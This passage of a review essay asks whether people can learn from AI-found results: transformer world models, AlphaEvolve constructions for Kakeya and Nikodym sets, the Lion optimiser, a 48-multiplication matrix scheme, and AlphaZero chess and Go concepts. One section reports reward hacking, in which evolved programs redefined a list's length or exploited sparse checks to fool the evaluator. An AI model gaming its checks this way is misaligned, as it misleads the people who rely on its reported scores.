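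The researchers then asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. They reasoned from the no free lunch theorem that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have an inductive bias towards answers consistent with it. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives directly from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. When they used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described these predictions, the result was nonsense, such as a force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

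Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. They assigned random labels to board positions, trained networks on a few labeled examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had learned from 20 million games scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training helped other designs, such as a simple recurrent network, whose score rose from 0.23 to 0.63. In a related test, networks that had to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

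These networks predict the next item in a sequence. They don't choose actions or get rewarded for reaching a goal, so they aren't model-free agents, and the results don't contradict Bush and colleagues or Richens and colleagues. The results do show that a nearly perfect score on one task is weak evidence for a general model, which is a reason to be cautious about agents too. The test is demanding, though, because a network might contain the right information and fail to use it during a short period of further training.

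Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the training set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were next to each other, such as 3,000 and 3,001, and it learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read positions back out of the network, a circular orbit came out blurred. A network without accurate positions can't work out distances, so it can't find a law that depends on them.

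Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. With these changes, the network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue the curve, much as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When they also restricted the input to the most recent positions, it covered too little of the path to fit an ellipse, and the network's activations came to represent the gravitational force instead.

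This is a good reason not to treat Vafa and colleagues' result as a general limit on transformers. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for, and they restricted the network to recent positions because, under Newton's equations, the next position depends only on recent ones. Someone studying an unknown system might not know which restriction to choose, or whether the network had found the physicist's model or a curve that fits equally well.

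Even a system with an explicit world model can succeed when the model is bad. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested leading model-based agents on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards although their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the models worked from images of the cart and pole, their predictions departed from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for one task may allow shortcuts, or that other parts of the agent may compensate for the model. This fits the theorem, which requires an accurate model only from agents that can pursue many goals. The predictions still have to be checked, because neither a high reward nor the label "world model" shows that they are accurate.

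### What a person gains from the agent's model

Suppose researchers extract an accurate model from an agent. For the small environment of Richens and colleagues, with 20 states and five actions, the complete model is a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, most of them zero. A person with this table could simulate the environment and calculate a good plan for any goal. They probably couldn't see what will generally happen just by looking at the table, so they would still have to find a theory behind the numbers that is intelligible in de Regt's sense.

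Taufeeque and colleagues can explain how the Sokoban agent finds a route and can deliberately change its behaviour. Their account of the agent is good, though 21 channels remain unexplained. They learned much less about Sokoban itself. The agent searches from both ends of the problem, a method programmers have used for decades, and the researchers could recognise it largely because they already knew it.

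## What have people learned from programs found by evolution?

People can read a program line by line, unlike a trained network's weights, so a search over programs should teach them more. Critics say it often doesn't. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues repeat the common complaint that automated systems in mathematics produce opaque constructions with little insight into why a result holds. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a mathematician writes that a proof that works only because a machine can check a huge number of cases may establish a fact without revealing much about it. Researchers have described several discoveries in enough detail to test this criticism.

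### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Suppose someone wants to join 50 points with as many lines as possible, without making any closed loop of three or four lines. An obvious method is to start with a random drawing and keep adding or removing lines when that improves the score. FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, introduced the idea of searching instead among short programs that each generate a candidate drawing.

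Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why searching among programs can help. The best solution to the 50-point problem, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description as code, while many of the mediocre drawings where the obvious method gets stuck probably don't. The search is therefore biased towards neat solutions, which people have the best chance of understanding.

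AlphaEvolve, which also has a language model rewrite high-scoring programs from a population, works on the same principle. The user supplies a simple starting program, an evaluator and a description of the problem, which the language model reads along with any advice from the user. The evaluator stays fixed throughout, because the language model can't edit it. The main differences from FunSearch are in scale:

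| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model edits | One function of 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Programs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a better language model | None | Some |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The larger programs can do more but are harder to read. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, a run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long.

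### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways, which differ a lot in how much people can learn from the programs.

In *search mode*, each program is itself a search method. The evaluator gives it a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and scores it by what it finds. Calling the language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that cheaply tries millions of constructions. The winning programs tend to make large changes early on and fine adjustments later. The final construction comes from a chain of specialised programs, so it's difficult to say how the search reached it, but people can still study the construction itself. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, wrote a separate paper after studying a construction that search mode had found for the arithmetic Kakeya problem.

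In *generalizer mode*, one program must produce a good construction for every problem size, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but a short program that succeeds on every size tested probably contains a general rule, which people can try to prove.

### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results on most, improved on them in several, and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one problem about integrals, the cheapest language model beat the best published bound for a few dollars, but on a harder problem it couldn't produce the most elaborate constructions.

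Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, two of the paper's authors, work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve. They had an interest in a favourable result, but the paper reports the failures and doesn't exaggerate the successes. It says that experts could probably have made some of the improvements with traditional methods. It concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

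If this is right, it affects how much people can learn. Mathematicians already understand the parts of a new combination of standard ideas, so the combination is fairly easy to explain, but the explanation may not teach them much.

### Kakeya sets

For a prime p, the points (x, y, z) with whole-number coordinates from 0 to p − 1 form a three-dimensional grid. Arithmetic wraps around, so if p is 5, then 3 + 4 = 2. A *Kakeya set* is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction. Mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be.

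Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. AlphaEvolve produced a construction that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 or 13. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the number of points and a proof:

number of points = p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. The researchers compared its results with the actual sizes for several primes. They then used another system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

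School algebra is enough to see why the construction works. Its main part consists of the points for which both of these expressions are square numbers in the wrap-around arithmetic, where g is a constant:

y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g

Along a line on which x increases by 1 at each step, y + z changes by a fixed amount per step. The first expression is therefore x² plus a multiple of x plus a constant that depends on where the line starts. If the line starts in the right place, the expression is a perfect square at every point, just as x² + 6x + 9 is always (x + 3)². The second expression works the same way with y − z. So for every direction in which x changes, the set contains a whole line. About half of all numbers are squares in this arithmetic, so about a quarter of the points satisfy both conditions, which explains the p³/4. Two smaller pieces provide the lines on which x stays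 the same.

This argument doesn't depend on the constant g, which only affects how much the pieces overlap. For p = 5, setting g to 0 gives a set of 55 points, and AlphaEvolve's value, (p − 1)/4 = 1, gives 53.

Someone who follows the argument can pass all three tests of understanding. They can correctly predict that any other value of g still gives a Kakeya set, deliberately change g to shrink the overlap, and use the trick with squares in other dimensions. So the charge of opacity is wrong here. But most of the insight was already in the literature. The best earlier construction had the same p³ and p² terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small remainder. In four dimensions, it matched a published construction exactly outside one three-dimensional slice, although the researchers hadn't given it that paper.

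In the four-dimensional case, the researchers also learned from Deep Think's proof of a connection with elliptic curves, which explains why the remainder grows like p to the power 1.5 instead of following a simple polynomial. They had to check the proof by hand because it was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes.

### Nikodym sets

People learned more from a related problem, which *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes step by step. For every point in the space, a *Nikodym set* must contain all the other points of some line through that point. The space is like the one for Kakeya sets, but the number of values per coordinate, q, can also be a power of a prime. The aim is again to make the set small by removing as many points from the space as possible.

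AlphaEvolve's first good construction in three dimensions removed eight curved surfaces of increasing complexity. Each has about q² points, which suggested that one could remove about 8q² points. Deep Think generalised this to more surfaces and produced an argument that the number could grow to about 2q² ln q, though its output included a note that the argument wasn't rigorous.

When the mathematicians inspected the argument, they found that the surfaces weren't needed. Removing points at random instead, each with a probability just under 2(log q)/q, proves Deep Think's bound in a few lines. A line through a given point has q − 1 other points, and the chance that all of them survive is just over 1/q². About q² lines pass through each point, so when q is large, at least one almost certainly survives intact.

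They then asked which surfaces would be best to remove. A line survives if it misses the surface, which happens when a certain polynomial has no solutions. For typical surfaces, the chance of this is about 1/2 for quadratic polynomials, 1/3 for cubic ones, and close to 0.37 for those of very high degree. Quadratic surfaces therefore destroy the fewest lines, so one can remove more surfaces. The number of surfaces k has to satisfy roughly (1/2)ᵏ = 1/q², so k is about 2.89 log q.

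Deep Think's output identified a flaw in this plan. A quadratic equation usually has either no solutions or two, and hardly ever one. If a point lies on a removed surface, almost every line through it hits that surface a second time, so the point has few usable lines left. Tao got round this by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures one at a time. According to Tao, these changes didn't come from any AI tool. They cost some of the gain:

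| What to remove in three dimensions | Points removed, as a multiple of q² log q | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 2 | Proved |
| Random quadratic surfaces, with repairs | 2.44 | Proved |
| Random quadratic surfaces, ideal case | 2.89 | Conjecture |

This is a much better case for learning from evolved programs, because Tao's explanation passes all three tests. It led to the prediction that quadratic surfaces would beat random points, which a later proof confirmed. The mathematicians also learned from it which part of the construction to change. The proof covers every dimension from three upwards when q is odd.

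Credit is harder to assign. AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated and wasn't the best, and people supplied most of the explanation. Removing random points is a standard technique, so a mathematician could have started there and perhaps reached the same theorem. But Tao says the computer explorations were instrumental in finding the construction and the proof. AlphaEvolve was what Krenn and colleagues call a "resource of inspiration".

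### Hints, experts and small examples

Georgiev and colleagues also looked for Nikodym sets in two dimensions, where q is a perfect square. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could remove only about q log q points, ignoring constant factors. When the researchers reran the experiment and told it that removing about q^1.5 points was possible, it immediately found constructions that removed a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full amount. If q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about 1,030,000.

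The hint contained no method, so it's surprising that it helped so much. The language model may have recognised the bound and recalled related work, or it may have dropped approaches that couldn't reach it. The paper doesn't establish which. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer later noticed that the construction was a special case of a known one. Researchers working on a truly open problem couldn't give this kind of hint with confidence, because they wouldn't know what bound was possible.

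The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They give no measurements, but this fits the evidence that search depends on the knowledge people put in.

When the researchers wanted programs that people could interpret and that worked for problems of every size, they showed AlphaEvolve the best earlier solutions only for small sizes. Less data seemed to give more general programs, which is encouraging for those who want general ideas. Presumably a rule that fits a few small cases is easier to find than one that reproduces the peculiarities of many large ones. Scoring a program on several related problems at once also helped.

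### Eleven mathematicians and their experiments

Tao and his co-authors had direct access to AlphaEvolve's developers and are not typical users. Bäuerle and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe. Over three months, participants ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own problems, about 200 each, and published several papers on what they found.

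Mathematicians usually looked first at the graph of the best score over time, rather than reading the programs, to see whether the search was still making real improvements or only tiny ones that chance or rounding could explain. Then they looked at the constructions and at pictures of them. Short AI-written summaries helped them decide which programs to examine more closely. Some let a search continue after it had succeeded, hoping for a simpler solution. One participant couldn't tell whether a good result was a lucky configuration or a new strategy. To find out, mathematicians tried to extract the idea behind a result and apply it to other problems, which amounts to the third test of understanding.

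They also had to check whether the progress was real. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, but they don't say how frequent. One participant said a search that seemed to be doing well was often cheating. One program defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length, so the evaluator measured the wrong thing. The developers had added an AI critic that checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new loopholes still appeared during the search.

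Georgiev and colleagues had similar trouble. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, a program can score well with a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. Closing such a loophole requires some thought about the mathematics.

Failed searches can also teach people about their problem. One participant wanted to cut the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible, but the score didn't show whether a new idea was closer to working. The participant and a developer discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, with a large penalty for each edge missed. The participant pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. To write a good evaluator, they had to define more precisely what they wanted and what counted as a near miss.

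Bäuerle and colleagues argue that this cycle of defining the goal and interpreting the results resolves the tension between automated search and human understanding. The participants published discoveries, but the study relied on interviews, messages and usage records and didn't test what the participants understood. They also had no strict limits on computing costs. The study supports the weaker claim that experts can extract ideas from these searches if they are prepared to run many of them and distrust the score.

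### The Lion optimiser

In mathematics, people who run the search usually want an explanation too. Engineers may be content with a program that works, in which case the explanation has to come later.

Lion is a program for training neural networks, which Xiangning Chen and colleagues found in 2023 by searching over programs. A training program of this type, called an *optimiser*, repeatedly receives the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each weight would increase the network's error. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, the *momentum*. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) sets out its steps:

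1. Blend the momentum with the new gradient.
2. Keep only the sign of the blend, +1 or −1.
3. Subtract η × (sign + λ × weight) from the weight.
4. Update the momentum, using different proportions from those in the first step.

Here η sets the size of the step, and λ, the *weight decay*, pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose a weight is 4, η is 0.01, λ is 0.1 and the blend is positive. The new weight is 4 − 0.01 × (1 + 0.4) = 3.986. The result would be the same if the blend were a hundred times larger, because Lion uses only the blend's sign.

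People could see that Lion worked without having a theory of it, but it wasn't obvious what it was doing. Later researchers showed that the step can also be described as a weighted average. In this example, 3.986 is 99.9% of the old weight, 4, plus 0.1% of −10, which is −1/λ. If the sign had been negative, the −10 would have been +10. So at every step, Lion moves each weight a small part of the way towards either −1/λ or +1/λ, and a weight that starts between these limits always stays between them.

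Lion uses a known method for constrained optimisation, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It minimises the error subject to all weights staying inside a box, and the weight decay sets the size of the box.

This account does well on all three tests. It predicts the limits of ±10 for λ = 0.1 before anyone trains a network. It also shows how to remove the box. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) analyses a quantity that keeps falling during an idealised version of Lion's training and contains a hidden term for the constraint. The paper removes this term by applying the decay only when the update is already moving a weight towards zero. The account is also useful beyond Lion. *LionMuon* (2026) describes both Lion and another optimiser, Muon, as Frank–Wolfe steps with differently shaped boundaries, and builds a new optimiser that alternates between them.

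Other work has shown what performance to expect from Lion. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves that Lion's convergence rate matches a known lower bound for the class of problems it studies. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a guarantee for training in which a few gradients are wildly wrong. This guarantee makes sense because a huge error in one gradient can't cause a huge step when the method uses only signs.

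Lion, an optimizer found by evolutionary search, was unexplained in 2023 but is now partly understood. Its update rule is only a few lines long, which greatly helped mathematicians analyse it with existing theory. They found that Lion minimizes the loss while keeping each weight within fixed limits, but they haven't explained why networks with weights limited in this way should perform well.

### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

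A *matrix* is a grid of numbers. The standard way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48, though it needed complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) that someone else had already announced a similar result.

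Saving one multiplication matters because the entries of the matrices can themselves be matrices, so people can apply the scheme repeatedly to its own multiplications. After ten rounds, it uses about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)¹⁰ is about 0.81.

The scheme is a list of 48 products. Each multiplies a sum of entries from the first matrix by a sum of entries from the second, with no visible reason for the choice of sums. It should therefore be a strong example for the claim that programs found by evolution are opaque.

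Dumas and colleagues looked for symmetries. Inserting a matrix and its inverse next to each other in a chain of multiplications doesn't change the result, because the two cancel. Any scheme can therefore be rewritten in a different form with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a group of 32 such rewritings that only shuffle the 48 products among themselves.

Under these 32 symmetries, the 48 products fall into one family of 16 and another of 32. Applying the symmetries to one product from each family generates all the others. Four of the symmetries generate the other symmetries, so two products and four symmetries are enough to recover the full list.

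Dumas and colleagues used this to remove the complex numbers. They only had to find a rewriting that gave ordinary fractions for two products and four symmetries, instead of checking all 48 products. The new version works in any number system where you can divide by two. They then used the same techniques to remove complex numbers from another of AlphaEvolve's schemes, which multiplies a 3-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-7 matrix.

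Others have continued this work. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller numerical errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version whose three tables of coefficients have 624 non-zero entries, down from 960 in the first version with fractions. Two of the tables are the same except for the order and signs of their rows and columns. Li, Wang and Hu found a family of 48-multiplication schemes that depend on one adjustable number. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that no two products in any member of this family have a factor in common, so a standard type of small rearrangement can't change it into another scheme. The paper also proves that any essentially different 48-multiplication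 scheme must differ from each member in at least four products.

This account does very well on the test of deliberate change, since people have rewritten the scheme to use simpler numbers, fewer coefficients and more accurate arithmetic. It can also support predictions. Researchers know in advance from the proof of isolation, for example, that a search using only those small rearrangements will get stuck at this scheme.

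The scheme does much less well on the third test. The techniques for rewriting it apply to other schemes, but nobody has found an idea in it that explains why 48 multiplications are enough, or that leads to a scheme with 47 over ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues say that the origin of such symmetries remains unclear, even for schemes that people found. People therefore have a good account of the artefact but hardly any new theory of the problem.

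More theory wouldn't necessarily give a better scheme for multiplying matrices. Mathematicians understand some of the symmetries in Strassen's method well enough to build a general family of schemes from them, which multiplies n-by-n matrices with n³ − n + 1 multiplications. For n = 2 this gives Strassen's seven, but for n = 4 it gives 61, far more than the 48 in the scheme AlphaEvolve found.

### Automating the explanation

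Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEVO*, criticize systems like AlphaEvolve for producing code and leaving people to explain it. Their system first evolves an algorithm without regard to whether anyone can explain it. It then searches the literature, designs and runs experiments, and writes a paper about why the algorithm works. They tried it on error correction for quantum computers and on neural networks that solve physics equations, and report that the resulting papers contained no invented references.

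Zhao and colleagues separate searching from explaining because scientists who have to explain everything as they go may avoid experiments with confusing results. This is a reasonable argument for searching first. But having to explain convincingly whatever the search found invites the just-so stories that worried Khalifa. An explanation can cite real references and still be false, and Zhao and colleagues would have stronger evidence if theirs had correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

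*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that builds a readable tree of concepts as it runs. A language model labels each program with the concepts it uses and arranges those concepts from general to specific. The system then compares how often each concept appears in good and bad programs. If a concept appeared in 60% of good programs and 20% of bad ones, it would count in a program's favour by a factor of three when the system chose the next parent. The method improved the search on several mathematical problems, mostly because it learned which concepts to avoid.

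A list of approaches that don't work is also useful to people, and scientists seldom publish one. But the list only shows correlations. A concept could look bad because the language model implements it badly, or because it usually appears alongside another concept that lowers the score. To find out whether the concept itself is bad, someone would have to deliberately add or remove it and see whether the score changes as predicted.

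People explain results slowly, and the number of results that need explaining is growing. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can verify them, write them up readably or referee them. Even the published proofs would be too many for mathematicians to work into a definitive form. The same could easily happen with evolved programs. At least five papers have studied the 48-multiplication scheme, and nobody yet knows where its symmetries come from.

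## Can people understand what a trained neural network has found?

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, so people can't read it line by line as mathematicians could read Lion's update rule. To find out how it works, they have to watch what it does, measure its activations, or replace it with something simpler. Researchers were already doing this in the early 1990s with networks of a few neurons. *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots* (Meeden, 1996) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who pointed out that such work reverses the usual order. Engineers traditionally use a high-level understanding of a task to find an algorithm, but here the working system comes first.

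### Small networks that control robots

Meeden's networks steered a modified toy car in a box 1.2 metres long, with a light in one corner. The car had to alternate between approaching the light and turning away from it, without stopping or touching the walls. Each network had 89 adjustable numbers, and one of its inputs indicated whether the current goal was to seek or avoid the light. Meeden trained some networks by reinforcement, adjusting the weights after every action, and evolved others with a genetic algorithm that used mutation and selection but no crossover.

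Meeden plotted the car's path and found that the two methods had produced different solutions. All nine successful networks trained by reinforcement used one set of movements to approach the light and another to leave it. Seven of the eight usable evolved networks used the same movements for both goals, such as a two-point turn that eventually left the car facing the right way. Because these networks seemed to rely little on the goal input, Meeden expected removing it to reduce their performance less.

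The prediction was about half right. Without the goal input, the share of actions that earned a punishment rose from 24% to 49% for the networks trained by reinforcement, and from 33% to 46% for the evolved ones. The evolved networks' performance fell less, but Meeden was surprised that it fell so much. These networks evidently depended on the goal in some way that wasn't visible in the plots.

Meeden also found that in three of the ten networks that had learned by reinforcement without a goal input, one internal unit partly replaced that input. The unit stayed at its maximum most of the time and dropped sharply just as the car reached the light, though it also dropped a few times when the car hadn't. These three networks needed about 20 steps to reach a goal, compared with 30 for the other seven. This suggests that the unit helped, but Meeden doesn't report switching it off to see whether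 the car then got lost.

Randall Beer, who studied even simpler agents, got further. In a well-known study, he evolved an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, and found that it swings back and forth under an object before settling on a response. His work on walking produced a more general result. In 1999, Beer, Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher analysed large populations of evolved networks of three, four and five neurons that made a simulated body walk. The best networks of each size had different weights, but the researchers could divide all of them into small groups of neurons in the same way. Each group stays in a steady state until a change in another group makes that state unstable. It then switches, which destabilises the next group, and so on in a closed cycle that forms the rhythm of walking.

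This holds for networks of different sizes with different weights, so it is a principle and not just an account of one artefact. It doesn't show that animals walk this way. Beer and his colleagues could also describe a network's complete behaviour in three to five equations, which is hopeless for larger systems such as AlphaZero's network, where a single layer has 16,384 numbers.

### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

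McGrath and colleagues reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that probes could detect many human chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that players didn't already have.

Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. To find the weights without human labels, they used the continuations that AlphaZero compares before each move. They looked for weights that give positions in the preferred continuation a higher weighted total than positions in a clearly worse one. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which are 5 and 2 in the preferred continuation and 3 and 2 in the worse one. Weights of 1 and 0 give totals of 5 and 3, so they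 satisfy the condition. The second activation gets no weight because it is the same in both continuations. In the real network, many lists of weights would work, and the method picks one that uses as few activations as possible. It can also find concepts that describe something to avoid, by reversing the condition.

To find difficult positions, the researchers chose ones where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so the better one would score about 61% against the other.

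Most of the resulting concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. One filter kept only concepts that could be taught. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

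The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded the activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both. "Novel" here means only that the pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so some player may already have had the idea.

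### Four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the players who tried to learn these concepts: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided. Then they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero preferred, but with no explanation in words and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

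| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

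The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times the standard error. But scores rose for eight concepts and fell for two, and with those counts the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 times the standard error. A cruder check ignores the size of the changes and counts only their direction. If studying made no difference and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the result only a proof of concept.

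A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the researchers did check that the early version of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones. A player who has just seen twelve puzzles with strange quiet solutions may start looking for such moves, and would probably do better on the next twelve whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible, because they look for such moves anyway.

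It's also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, and retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. A player can check this explanation by moving the pawn back.

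But the reason applies to only one position. A second puzzle for the same concept involves a different sacrifice, with play on both sides of the board, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two have in common. Their best description is that the concept uses tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, which is too vague to predict a move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so players may be able to learn a pattern that nobody has put into words.

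### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play alone, reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Go players have used such programs as teachers since about 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of human play had barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs came out.

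Players also left known sequences earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues marked the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the records. Before superhuman programs appeared, these moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' index of quality, after adjusting for player and move number. Afterwards, the marked moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, so the gap nearly closed.

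Players could have improved by memorising the program's moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways. The roughly 60% of human moves that differ from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game. Players also played better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's choices, when a memorised sequence no longer helps.

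These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but they don't show that players know why their moves work. Someone can copy a habit, such as invading a corner early, without copying a sequence, and the habit may work in positions that nobody has seen. A move that differs from the program's top-ranked move can still be its second-ranked one. The tests also don't rule out a good deal of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero.

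Access to the programs seems to have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players who could use the software improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who couldn't use it, did not. It also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Players weren't asked to explain their moves in any of this research, so it's only weak evidence about what they understand, though it's good evidence that people can learn from a network.

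### A strategy that people could explain

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked participants what they were doing. Participants moved through small networks of linked points, where each link changed their score by between −50 and +400, and had ten moves to collect as much as possible. A player who always takes the best immediate reward can get up to 2,000 by earning 200 ten times. A player who accepts three losses of 50 early on can reach links worth 400 and get up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

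In the 15 groups without machines, only one of 600 participants found the second strategy. A small neural network trained by Q-learning found it in about five minutes, with no model of the task and no planning. The researchers put three such networks into the first of five generations in another 15 groups. Participants in later generations picked a player from the previous generation, watched that player's moves, and then played on their own. They got no explanation and didn't know whether they were watching a machine.

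In nine of these 15 groups, at least one person in every later generation used the better strategy, even though the machines were no longer taking part. The groups differed even more in how participants described their play in writing. About 30% to 50% of participants in the groups that had started with machines mentioned taking losses on purpose, while almost nobody in the other groups did. Since every puzzle was new, these people had worked out a rule from examples and could state it. Nobody has shown that the grandmasters did both.

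The rule fits in one sentence, however, and the researchers had chosen the task so that people could learn it. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long and exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. Even in the final experiment, many participants didn't mention the strategy. People can therefore learn reasons by watching a network if the reasons are short. No one knows whether most of what AlphaZero's network contains can be stated that briefly.

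### Replacing the network with something readable

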